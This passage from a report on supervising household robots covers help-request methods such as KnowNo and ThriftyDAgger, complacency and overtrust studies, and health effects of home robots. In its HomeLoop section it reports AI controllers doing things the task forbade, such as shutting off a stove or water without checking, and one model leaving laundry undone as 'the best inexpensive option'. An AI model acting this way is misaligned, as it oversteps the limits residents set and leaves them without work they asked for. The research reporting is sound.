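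In the eleventh month, the doctor changes the prescription. This is real drift, because the drawer, the hour and the patient look the same as before. The robot's clean record now works against the household, since it shows how dependably the robot will bring the old tablet. The label check may fail as well, because the old packs still have the right name and date on them. The daughter therefore takes these steps the same day:

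1. She pauses the routine and removes all the old packs.
2. She enters the new drug, dose, times and start date, and the pharmacist compares them with the prescription.
3. She makes sure that the robot has deleted the old rule, so that it can't return to it as a habit.
4. She goes back to watching until the robot has chosen the right pack 30 times. Earlier evidence about walking and gripping still counts if the new packs are the same size.
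5. If the new tablet is due twice a day, she tests separately that the robot brings a second dose but never a third.

If nobody tells the robot that the prescription has changed, inspecting one daily run in ten would still take about ten days on average to find the mistake. Permission that expires automatically would be safer. If the pharmacist supplies packs for 28 days, the robot should stop after day 28 until somebody checks the routine against the current prescription and renews it.

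### Whether to relax supervision early

One reason to relax supervision early is the effort it takes. Watching a five-minute routine every day for 300 days takes 25 hours. For many chores, that is more trouble than the mistakes it prevents. If refolding a towel takes half a minute, it isn't worth spending five minutes watching the robot fold four of them. Giving instructions is work too, and Patel and Chernova argue that only a robot that acts without being asked fully relieves people of the burden of delegating.

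A further argument comes from research on self-driving cars. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, doubt that anyone can fully prove a machine-learning system safe before its release. They would accept some uncertainty if the expected safety is acceptable and feedback after release quickly reduces that uncertainty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related method, "confidence bootstrapping", which limits risk in early use and relaxes the limits as the record of safe operation grows. A household does much the same if it has the robot lay the table with plastic plates before allowing breakable ones.

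The argument for keeping supervision is that a household's own experience can't rule out rare, severe errors. A daily routine would have to run without a failure for more than 800 years to show that a grave mistake happens less than once in 100,000 runs. Learning from feedback doesn't help if the first failure kills somebody. Basich and colleagues likewise recommend tighter initial limits where failure would have serious consequences.

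How soon a household can reduce supervision depends mostly on whether someone can discover and undo a mistake before it does harm. With towels, plates and toys, someone usually can, so the household can reasonably cut back after 30 clean runs, or even sooner. For medicine, hot liquids or anything near a baby, a long clean record is not enough to justify removing the last check. But a tired person who has watched 200 perfect runs is also a poor safeguard. A locked drawer with one dose in it, for example, protects a grandmother better than another month of watching.

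## Requests for help and human attention

When nobody watches a robot continuously, the household depends on the robot to detect situations it can't handle and on a person to answer its questions correctly. If the robot detects 90% of those situations and people answer 80% of its questions correctly, it gets useful help in only 72% of those situations.

### Measuring doubt with KnowNo

Many robots plan their next action with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can be confident and wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo that uses the model's scores to decide when the robot should ask:

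1. The language model proposes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score. The scores add up to 1, but they are not reliable probabilities.
3. The developers have already collected typical situations and labelled the right action in each. The scores that the model gave to the right actions in this calibration set fix a threshold.
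4. The robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. For *N* calibration situations and a tolerated failure rate *ε*, the developers sort the scores of the right actions from highest to lowest and take the one in place (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. With 19 situations and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, that is place 18, the second-lowest score. Suppose it is 0.22. The robot then treats two requests differently:

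| Option | "Bring me my cup" | "Water the fern" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Blue cup on the table: 0.48 | Fern on the windowsill: 0.90 |
| B | Blue cup in the dishwasher: 0.27 | Fern in the bathroom: 0.05 |
| C | White cup on the shelf: 0.15 | Palm in the hall: 0.03 |
| D | Glass on the table: 0.06 | Cut flowers: 0.01 |
| E | Not listed: 0.04 | Not listed: 0.01 |
| Result | A and B pass, so the robot asks which cup | Only A passes, so the robot waters it |

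If a new situation is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last among the 20 scores. The right action falls below the threshold only if its score is one of the lowest two, so it passes 90% of the time. If a wrong action also passes, the person chooses between them. A set of 19 can be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues used 400 situations, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label.

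The researchers also tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, aiming for the right plan in 85% of trials. The robot chose the right plan in 87% and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it chose correctly in 62%. With a simpler way of using the scores, it had to ask in 81% of trials to do equally well. The researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so ordinary requests at home should lead to fewer questions.

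### Limits of the guarantee

KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of action but not whether the robot can carry it out. In the office kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but finished the task in only 76%.

The guarantee is also an average over all situations. Suppose a robot asks for help in 60 of 100 situations, acts alone in the other 40, and succeeds in 90 overall. All ten failures could be among the 40, which would make the robot wrong a quarter of the time when it acts alone. Similarly, a robot that gets 95 of 100 requests right may fail at all five that involve medicine. A manufacturer should therefore calibrate serious tasks separately, but strict targets require many examples. The formula requires at least 99 calibration situations for a failure rate of 1%, and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, every option passes, so the robot always asks.

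The right action must also be among the options. The fifth option, "not listed", covers cases where the other four are wrong, but only if the language model scores it high enough. For example, a model whose training data didn't include feeding tubes may propose four ways to serve soup to someone who uses one, and score "not listed" at 0.01.

Finally, new situations have to resemble the calibration set for the guarantee to hold. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a mathematics paper, proves that if the new situations differ from the old by an amount *ρ*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the guaranteed success rate falls by *ρ*. For example, if 15% of the robot's situations are of a new kind after a baby arrives, a 90% guarantee falls to 75%. The true rate may stay higher, but the family can't rely on that and has no easy way to measure *ρ*. The manufacturer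 then needs to calibrate again with situations from homes with babies.

### Doubt during a movement

KnowNo helps a robot choose between two cups, but it can't detect that the chosen cup is slipping. The robot can detect a slip only if it keeps measuring its uncertainty while it moves.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method in which the robot hands over control when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. The researchers measure unfamiliarity by training several copies of the controller on different samples of the same lessons. The more the copies differ on the next movement, the less the lessons cover the situation. A familiar situation, such as moving a spoon close to someone's mouth, can still be risky, so the robot also learns to estimate its chance of finishing the task from its current position.

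The user sets how often the robot may hand over control, such as in 1% of time steps, and the software derives the handover thresholds from the robot's earlier experience. The robot takes control back only when its next movement would closely match the person's and the estimated risk is below a stricter limit than the one for handovers. This stops control from switching back and forth.

In a simulation, the robot threaded a ring over a peg in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts with help, which it requested an average of 1.35 times per attempt. It needed both measures of doubt to succeed every time. With help, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts without the risk estimate and in 12 of 20 without the unfamiliarity measure. A real surgical robot routed a cable around four pegs in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help, which it requested an average of 0.4 times per attempt.

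Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera pictures and an instruction directly into movements. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained small detectors to recognise signs of uncertainty inside such a model while a real arm handled food items and a pot in a toy kitchen. One detector learned from labels for every step, and another only from whether each attempt had succeeded. The researchers compared both with a conformal threshold:

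| Detector | First request in a failed attempt | Requests per failed attempt | Requests per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels for every step | Step 5.6 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| Trained on success or failure only | Step 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| Conformal threshold | Step 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.46 |

In a home where the robot completes 20 chores successfully each day, the first detector would interrupt the family needlessly about 14 times, and the second two or three times. But the second detector reacts later, when the cup may already be on the floor. The second is better for chores like picking up toys, while the first, which is more sensitive, is better for chores involving glass or hot food.

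Under familiar conditions, the detector trained on every step found 78% of the steps in which the robot needed help, and 80% of its requests for help were justified. Households most need such methods to work when objects have been moved or new ones introduced, but all the methods performed worse when the researchers made these changes.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, a method in which the robot estimates how far its next movement would be from an expert's and asks for help if the gap exceeds a threshold. To set this threshold, the researchers try many values on a set of test tasks and count how many tasks fail under each. They keep only the values with so few failures that luck is an unlikely explanation, then choose the one that leads to the fewest requests.

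This test is strict. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 10%, there are 20 candidate thresholds, and the researchers accept a 5% risk of approving a bad one. A threshold then passes only if it causes at most two failures in 100 test tasks. Testing all 20 takes 2,000 attempts, which is easy to do in a simulator but far too many to ask of a family. R2-VLA raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over an earlier method that never asked for help, and it reached its target in most settings. But all of these tests were simulations in which an expert always supplied the correct movement.

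The way researchers choose when a robot gets help can also make a method look better than it is. *VLAConf* (2026) compares ways of giving a simulated robot expert help in about 10, 20 or 30% of its attempts. It selects those attempts by their highest risk score from start to finish, which a robot in a kitchen can't know in advance. The paper describes this as a retrospective analysis.

A robot can also learn to ask for help at the moments when a person would step in, as *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) proposes. However, people tend to step in when a robot stalls, so a robot trained this way may ask too rarely when it is moving steadily in the wrong direction.

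A two-legged robot may also need human attention when it cannot stop safely. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes PRISM, a monitor that alerts a human operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely, for example because people surround it, the floor is slippery or it is holding something. The researchers found such conditions in simulation, and their partner Siemens demonstrated the monitor on a robot a little over four feet tall. In the study, stopping safely meant standing with both arms down, which still requires power. At home, the alert has to come before the robot enters a narrow corridor, because the operator has few options once it is halfway through.

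### Smoke alarms, leaks and falls

In an emergency, a robot that asks for help may have to act before anyone answers. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models as controllers of a robot in a simulated house with cameras, sensors and residents. The same smoke alarm could come from a pan about to catch fire, a pan already burning, a resident frying food or a faulty sensor. Each cause called for a different response, so the robot had to find out which it was.

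The best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 61.9% across 20 household tasks. Together, the six models failed 122 runs. In 42 of those runs, the model did something the task forbade, such as shutting off the water after a harmless spill, and in 16 it failed to make a necessary intervention. Astra switched off the stove about half a second after the alarm, before looking at a picture, both when the pan was on fire and when someone was cooking. It had time to check, because the pan that was only heating would not ignite until 170 seconds after the alarm.

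Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, had the opposite weakness. In the main house, it left the cook alone but made only one of 20 required emergency calls. It also did worse in ten other homes, where it passed 42% of the tasks it attempted, compared with 60% for the same tasks in the main house. In seven of eight new homes, it switched off the stove while someone was cooking, a mistake it had not made in the main test.

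HomeLoop counts a spoiled dinner and a missed emergency call as equal failures, but a family would consider the missed call worse. Turning off a stove is easy to undo, so the robot can reasonably do it whenever nobody answers within about 30 seconds. Calling the fire brigade for burnt toast is a more serious mistake, so the robot should look first and ask anyone who is at home. Reacting quickly is a bigger problem when the action can do harm, such as moving a person who has fallen.

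A spoken request can also make a robot act too readily. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026) tested situations in which a robot could either help or wait. The robot picked something up in 61.1% of cases when it had an explicit request, and in 45.6% when it relied on changes in the scene. Even when it relied on scene changes, it sometimes acted on too little evidence.

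### Why people stop paying attention

When a robot asks for help, the person who answers may have had nothing to do with it for weeks. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the rare cases that the machine can't handle. But operators lose skills they don't use, and someone who hasn't been controlling the process needs time to work out what is going on. People also can't stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most operator training.

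Part of this carries over to homes. People forget how to free a robot's hand from a drawer or restart the robot after it stops, and they may no longer know when to take each pill. They don't forget how to fold a towel, even after a robot has done it for a year.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability justifies, usually because of other work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of these faults. A parent who supervises a robot while cooking is more like the busy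 volunteers, and may see no reason to check a robot that has worked well for months.

People also overlook things because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures cluttered with other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

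If checking medicine packs works in the same way, and a robot picks the wrong pack 10% of the time, the person checking will miss 16 wrong packs per 1,000 picked. If the robot's error rate falls to 1%, the person will miss three. Cutting the robot's mistakes tenfold therefore cuts the mistakes that get through only about fivefold. The improvement is still well worth having, but the manufacturer can't assume the person will catch the same share of mistakes as before.

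### Overtrust in robots

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its performance justifies. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each volunteer to a meeting room in an office building, guiding half of them badly. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, including those who had seen it make mistakes minutes earlier. Some may have trusted the university, rather than the robot, to keep them safe, so the result may overstate how readily people would follow a robot in a real fire.

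In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), 40 people visited a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. The robot asked them to do unusual things, such as throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice into a potted plant, and about two-thirds poured the juice. Visitors who had seen the robot make errors rated it as less trustworthy but were about as likely as the others to do what it asked. Whether visitors could undo the result affected their compliance more than the robot's errors did.

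In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a robot outside a locked student residence and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone did so. When the robot appeared to be delivering food, 16 of 21 did. A plausible reason makes people more willing to help a robot, whether or not the reason is true. A household robot that explains its proposals well may therefore get more of the bad ones approved too.

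None of the three experiments took place in the participants' own homes, and each lasted less than a day. They are good evidence that people go along with an unfamiliar robot, but a weak basis for predicting whether a family would do the same after seeing its robot make mistakes for six months.

### The cost of asking

A robot that asks for help interrupts whatever the person is doing. Hoque and colleagues had ten people look after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game, which stood in for work such as cooking. With an older method, SafeDAgger, the robots asked for help 22 times per session, the players found about 18 pairs of cards, and the robots completed three tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots asked eight times, the players found 33 pairs, and the robots completed nine tasks. When people had to watch all three robots themselves and decide when to step in, the robots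 completed five tasks. Fewer, better-timed requests helped both the people and the robots. However, the sessions were short, and the study did not test requests that wake people up.

Frequent questions also lead people to say yes out of habit, without considering the question. This has long happened in hospitals with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of alerts. Many overrides were reasonable because the alerts were irrelevant, and dismissing irrelevant alerts is how the habit forms. If a robot asks 20 times a day and the answer is yes 19 times, saying yes soon becomes the quickest way to dismiss the question.

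A sleeping user can't answer a robot's request, and one who has just woken may answer badly. In *Effects of Sleep Inertia on Cognition* (2006), Wertz, Ronda and colleagues found that volunteers did worse at adding numbers just after waking than after more than 24 hours without sleep. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget for requests at night, when fewer operators may be available. But in their scheme a lower budget raises the thresholds for asking, so the robot would carry on in situations where it would have asked during the day. Instead, a household should give the robot fewer chores at night and let it wake people only for emergencies.

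Someone with dementia may say yes to please the robot, repeat the last option they heard, or answer a different question. KnowNo's guarantee assumes faithful answers. If a robot asks in two-thirds of situations and a fifth of the answers are wrong, its success rate could fall by about 13 percentage points. For a harmless choice, such as tea or juice, the robot should accept the answer because the decision is the person's own. For a choice that could do harm, it can repeat the question a few minutes later with the options in a different order. Matching answers don't prove that the person has understood, but if the answers differ, a carer should decide.

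A robot that tries too hard to avoid bothering people may also leave its work undone. When ElMallah and colleagues showed Astra a price for each action, it left the laundry in the dryer, told the resident, and called this "the best inexpensive option". With prices shown, it passed 10 tasks instead of 12. The manufacturer should therefore count both the questions a robot asks and the chores it leaves to the household.

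### Better requests

How well a person can help depends on the information in the request. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a browser game in which people drove a robot, connected its parts or fetched things for it. One of two groups of helpers had extra information, such as labels on the robot's parts or the names of rooms. Both groups got requests from the same collection, but informed helpers completed 76.2% of the tasks and uninformed helpers completed 47.9%. The people who wrote the requests knew that some helpers would lack the extra information.

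The gap was smaller when language models wrote the requests, with informed helpers scoring 73.9% and uninformed helpers 57.5%. The researchers collected these results separately, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the models wrote better requests. In the repair task, uninformed helpers did better when a request gave a part's shape and colour as well as its name. The helpers could not ask questions, which makes the game harder than talking to a robot in the kitchen.

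"Gripper obstructed, continue?" is a poor request for a babysitter. A better one would be: "My left hand is stuck in the drawer under the kettle. Please pull the drawer towards you. I won't move until you say 'done'." She then knows where to go, what to do, and that the arm will stay still while she does it.

| Remedy | What it improves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions | Fewer interruptions and less approval by habit | The robot acts alone in more doubtful cases unless it also drops some chores |
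| More specific questions | People without special knowledge can help | Longer to listen to; a good explanation can also sell a bad plan |
| Showing the intended action | The person can spot the wrong cup or room before the robot moves | A picture of the plan doesn't show whether the grip will hold |
| Occasional practice | People remember how to stop, free and restart the robot | Takes time, and families will skip it |
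| A second contact person | Somebody answers if the first person is asleep or out | Knows less about the home; each may assume that the other has answered |

The easiest way for a robot to interrupt people less often is to save up questions that can wait. If it is unsure about five objects while tidying, it can put them in a basket and ask about all of them at dinner. When it does ask, people should have to look at the object to answer. "Which date is on this pack?" is harder to answer out of habit than "Is this the right pack?", as long as the robot hasn't just read the date aloud.

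Showing the intended action works best when the person can compare it with something. The robot can point at the blue cup or shine a light on the place where it plans to put a vase. If two options are close, it should show both in the same way, because a tired person will tend to accept whichever one is marked as the default.

Each adult could practise briefly once a month by stopping the robot in the middle of a harmless chore, freeing an object from its hand and restarting it. Airports go further by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that staff check, so that real weapons don't seem so rare. A household could do the same with medicine by having the robot occasionally offer an empty pack with the wrong date. The family must know that such tests happen, and the robot must take the pack back whatever the answer. These tests are unsuitable for patients with dementia, who could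 become confused or frightened.

A second contact helps most when the two people are busy at different times. If each answers in time in 80% of cases, and their availability is independent, at least one should answer in 96%. The figure is lower for a couple who both work from nine to five, so a retired neighbour may be a better second contact than the other parent. A remote operator can also be the second contact if the household has agreed to it. The robot should contact one person at a time and tell the first when it passes the question on, so that two people don't give conflicting answers.

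Suppose the grandmother doesn't respond when the robot brings her eight o'clock tablet. After two minutes, the robot could lock the pack away and send her daughter a picture and a short message. If the daughter hasn't replied by 8:15, the robot sends the neighbour a longer message with details of who needs the tablet, where to find the pack and what date must be on it. The neighbour should also check on the grandmother, because her silence may have nothing to do with the tablet.

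## Effects on the health of the people in the home

A domestic robot can affect people's health without causing an accident. An older woman may lose strength over several months if a robot brings her water and she no longer walks to the kitchen for it, and a bright light on the robot's charger can disturb her sleep every night. Accident records would not include either effect. Trials in private homes are the best way to find such effects, but they have been small and short, and none of those described here used a walking humanoid.

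### Three weeks with Hobbit

In the 2010s, a European research project lent a robot called Hobbit to 18 older people who lived alone in Austria, Greece and Sweden. Each person kept it for three weeks, and the trials lasted 372 days in total. Hobbit has wheels, one arm and a touch screen, and is 125 cm tall. It drove around by itself, picked things up from the floor, looked for people who had fallen, offered exercises and played music. The researchers set no timetable, so people used it as they liked.

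The project aimed to make people feel safer at home. The researchers measured this with the Falls Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire about how confident someone is of doing everyday things, such as having a bath, without falling. The 16 people with complete data, aged 75 to 89, did not become significantly more confident (*p* = 0.265). Differences at least as large as those measured would arise by chance about one time in four even if the robot had no effect. With so few people, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

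Technical faults are a likely reason for the result. People most valued Hobbit's ability to pick things up from the floor, but this worked without difficulty on only 18% of the days. Their emotional attachment to the robot weakened over the three weeks, mainly because of such problems.

Some other problems would probably not have come up in a laboratory. The lights on the Hobbit robot's switches, screen and eyes were too bright for people who were trying to sleep. In summer, the robot gave off unpleasant heat. Many homes had door thresholds as high as 25 mm. The researchers bridged these with mats and ramps, which helped the robot, but a loose mat can trip someone using a walking frame.

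### Trials from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. Half of them spent four weeks with BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, and the other half had no robot. Human operators wrote the robot's replies at all hours, and relatives could send messages through it.

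On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, the robot group improved by 3.7 points and the other group by 0.6. On a well-being scale from 0 to 25, the robot group gained 1.9 points more than the other group. Depression and self-rated health did not improve significantly more in the robot group than in the other group.

This is good evidence that the service as a whole helped a little. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, more than twice what they found. The trial can't separate the robot's effect from that of the human operators. Each participant exchanged messages with the operators five or six times a day on average. People with cognitive or physical impairments could not take part, and one participant left because of a hearing problem, according to *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*.

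Results for other companion robots are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness and depression improved more in those with a care robot than in those without one. Fifteen people who repeatedly spent time with a robot called LOVOT also felt less lonely, but they had no comparison group. With a third robot, Hyodol, the changes were not statistically significant.

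Robots with arms have been tested in much smaller trials. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-day trial with a 39-year-old man who had been paralysed for 19 years. He controlled Stretch, a light wheeled robot with one arm, through sleeves that picked up faint muscle signals in his forearms. Using the robot, he fetched a drink, wiped his face and photographed his aquarium.

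Over the final seven days, he got about 33 seconds faster each day at fetching a cup and drinking from it, and he rated the work as less demanding. The robot's arm once touched his torso by mistake but did not injure him. The sleeves needed recalibrating about twice a day, and a researcher stayed nearby, ready to stop the robot. The trial shows that such a robot can give one person back some independence, but it does not show that a family could run the system without help.

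Feeding robots have also been tested in a few homes. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) mentions a five-day home trial in which two people used a robot called FEAST. It concludes that feeding robots have done well on safety and comfort in real-world tests, although cost and complexity remain obstacles. In *WAFFLE* (2025), researchers tested the same robot in the homes of two people with motor impairments. In an earlier phase, participants had opened their mouths too early and stopped the robot by accident, so the researchers made it finish its approach once it was within 5 cm of the mouth. This makes meals smoother, but a user who changes their mind in the last 5 cm needs another way to stop the robot.

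Four weeks or even two months may be too short a time to judge a robot that will stay for years. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) points out that people's engagement changes as the novelty wears off. Strength, habits and family visits may also take months to change.

### Grading the evidence

The grades below rate the strength of the evidence for an effect in private homes, not how serious the effect is. "Moderate" requires a controlled home trial, and "low" means a home trial without a comparison group. "Very low" covers opinions, surveys and evidence from care homes. "Reasoning only" means the effect is plausible, but none of the trials above measured it.

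| Effect | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Less loneliness | Controlled trials of small companion robots | Moderate for those robots; reasoning only for large ones |
| More confidence about not falling | No significant change with Hobbit | Low |
| More independence for disabled people | Home trials with one or two people | Low |
| Sleep disturbed by lights | Hobbit's home trials | Low |
| Tripping or being startled | Concerns in care homes | Very low |
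| Stress from being watched | Interviews and polls | Very low |
| Loss of control | Surveys and interviews | Very low |
| Unhealthy attachment | Public concerns | Very low |
| Fewer family visits | Studies with conflicting results | Very low |
| Less movement, weaker muscles | No measurements | Reasoning only |
| Less strain for carers | No measurements | Reasoning only |
| Infection from a dirty robot hand | No measurements | Reasoning only |
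| Medicine and allergen errors | No error counts from homes | Reasoning only |

### Movement, tripping and sleep

A robot that fetches everything for someone reduces how much they exercise. Suppose it saves an older man 20 trips to the kitchen each day, and each round trip is 20 metres. That is 400 metres, or roughly 670 steps. If he used to walk 3,000 steps a day, he now walks over a fifth less. Older people who start walking much less can lose leg strength within weeks, which makes them more likely to fall.

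A robot can often do just the risky part of a chore and leave the rest to the person. For example, it can carry a cup while a man who uses a walking frame walks beside it with both hands on the frame. This keeps him moving and prevents a spill, as long as the robot stays out of the frame's way.

The main evidence on tripping comes from care homes. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes corridors full of walkers, wheelchairs and hoists, which people can trip over or bump into. It recommends placing the robot's charging station and cables where they don't block movement or add new hazards. Private homes are often narrower and more cluttered, so the advice applies there too, especially to the path between the bed and the toilet.

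A robot can also make someone fall by startling them. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), researchers asked care-home staff, therapists and relatives about robots, and concluded that any sudden fright could endanger frail residents. The study gathered concerns and did not count falls, but the precautions are simple. The robot can approach from the front and speak before it moves. The Hobbit robot announced that it was about to reverse out of its charging station, because its only rear sensor was a bumper.

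Of 110 older people who answered a question for the Hobbit project, 62% wanted a robot to be active at night, presumably in case something happened. But an active robot makes noise and light, which can disturb sleep. The World Health Organization recommends that single noises in a bedroom stay below about 45 decibels. A buyer can check this roughly by holding a phone near the pillow. A good compromise is for the robot to wait in the dark outside the bedroom and move only if somebody calls or a sensor detects a fall.

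A robot could save carers from bending, carrying laundry and fetching things during the night, but it may also create work. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that in private homes, relatives often have to set the robot up and fix its faults. If the robot saves a daughter 20 minutes of laundry but she spends 25 minutes freeing it from a rug and cleaning its hands, she is worse off.

### Hygiene, medicine and allergens

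A robot that cleans a toilet and then makes a sandwich can carry bacteria from the bathroom to the food. A person would wash their hands in between, but a robot's hand can be hard to clean because it has joints, seams and often a soft cover, and the robot can't see or feel bacteria. If 10,000 bacteria stick to the hand in the bathroom, and a tenth of those remaining come off on each object it touches, the first object gets 1,000 and the tenth still gets almost 400. For norovirus, which causes vomiting, fewer than 100 particles may be enough to infect someone.

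None of the home trials measured whether a robot spreads germs when it uses the same gripper for different tasks. Robots are already used this way. In the trial with Stretch, one gripper wiped a table, brought a towel to a man's face and fetched his drink. In care homes, robots need surfaces that staff can wipe down. The older people who helped to design Hobbit also asked for soft but washable materials. Soft covers reduce the force of a collision, so manufacturers should look for washable ones rather than leave them out.

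The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has a heading on damage that cleaning and disinfection could cause to robots, but only in the chapter on wearable robots. The chapter for all service robots has no heading on hygiene. A buyer should therefore ask which cleaning products the robot's hand can withstand and how often the manufacturer has tested this.

The safest rule is to let the robot work in the bathroom or with food, but not both. If a household wants both, it should take these precautions:

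- The robot handles food first and cleans the bathroom last.
- It uses separate cloths and separate, differently coloured gloves for the two rooms.
- After a bathroom job, the software blocks all food tasks until an adult confirms that the hand and wrist are clean.
- Somebody also cleans the wheels or feet, especially if a baby crawls on the floor.

Disinfectant doesn't destroy allergens such as peanut proteins, so somebody has to wash them off with detergent. If a child in the home has a severe nut allergy, the robot should not handle nuts at all.

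Medicine errors can do harm gradually as well as suddenly. A robot that misses 2% of doses for someone who takes two tablets a day misses about 15 a year. One late tablet may not matter, but regular gaps can let blood pressure rise without obvious symptoms. Counting the remaining packs at the end of each week will reveal missed doses.

### Stress and how to measure it

Psychological safety means protection from mental harm such as stress and discomfort. A robot can threaten it even when it stays within every limit on physical contact. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), a study of factory robots, explains that a robot may cause stress by breaking social conventions. In a home, a robot might come too close during a meal or stand in a bedroom doorway while someone gets dressed. If the robot has cameras, people may feel watched even when no remote operator is connected.

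Unpredictable movement also causes stress, which a robot can reduce by showing what it is about to do. The Hobbit robot turned its head towards whatever it was dealing with. It looked down while driving and up when it was ready to listen, and people understood this without an explanation. People may also feel less in control if a robot starts chores unasked. Of 113 older people surveyed for the Hobbit project, 73% wanted a robot to do only what they told it.

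Researchers measure stress in three main ways, each with a weakness:

| Method | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Ratings of safety, effort or well-being | People may be polite, forgetful or unable to answer |
| Signals from the body | Heart rate, sweating, stress hormones in saliva | Stairs, coffee and the time of day change them too |
| Behaviour | Closed doors, avoided rooms, switching the robot off | Somebody has to notice, and there may be another reason |

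In *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), five people per task rated on a seven-point scale how safe they felt after a robot fed them or helped prepare a meal. The man who used Stretch answered the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on mental and physical effort, time pressure, performance and frustration. In *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), researchers assessed the mental load on a man who controlled a four-legged robot at home, and asked whether he would prefer help from a robot or a person.

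Such ratings describe the session that has just ended, so they don't show whether someone has been tense for three months. To find that out, the household has to ask the same questions before the robot arrives and repeatedly afterwards, then compare the answers. Volunteers in trials may also be calmer than the average family. Only 8 of 112 people surveyed for the Hobbit project found the idea of a robot at home frightening, but a household should still ask all its members how they feel before buying one.

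The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 includes mental stress among its general hazards and gives it its own clause (4.9.3), next to the one on physical stress and posture. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) argues that the 2014 edition does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. However, ISO does not list mental stress among the draft's main changes, so the older edition may already cover it in some form. A buyer should ask what the manufacturer tested under this clause, with whom, and for how long, because an afternoon of testing with healthy adults would be poor evidence for a household where someone has dementia.

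### Attachment, dependence and loneliness

Attachment to a robot can comfort someone, but it becomes a problem if they put the robot ahead of people or suffer when it breaks. Members of the public who took part in *Who Owns The Robot?* worried about inappropriate attachment, particularly among vulnerable users such as children. Users of the Hobbit robot became less attached to it over time, but people might grow more attached to a robot that works well.

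A household can test how much it depends on the robot by switching it off for a day. Everyone should still get their meals and medicine and be able to call for help. If not, the household needs a backup, because the robot will eventually break down and the manufacturer may stop supporting it.

A robot that does housework may make the person it helps lonelier. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* cites research suggesting that such robots can reduce family visits, and other research suggesting that companion robots can reduce loneliness. A son who comes on Saturdays to do the laundry may stop coming once a robot does it, or he may use the time to have lunch with his mother. Families should agree on how often they will visit before a robot takes over the chores.

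### Who is most exposed

Children touch the floor the most and put their hands in their mouths, so they are more exposed to whatever the robot carries out of the bathroom. A young child may also believe the robot has feelings, and obey it or confide in it.

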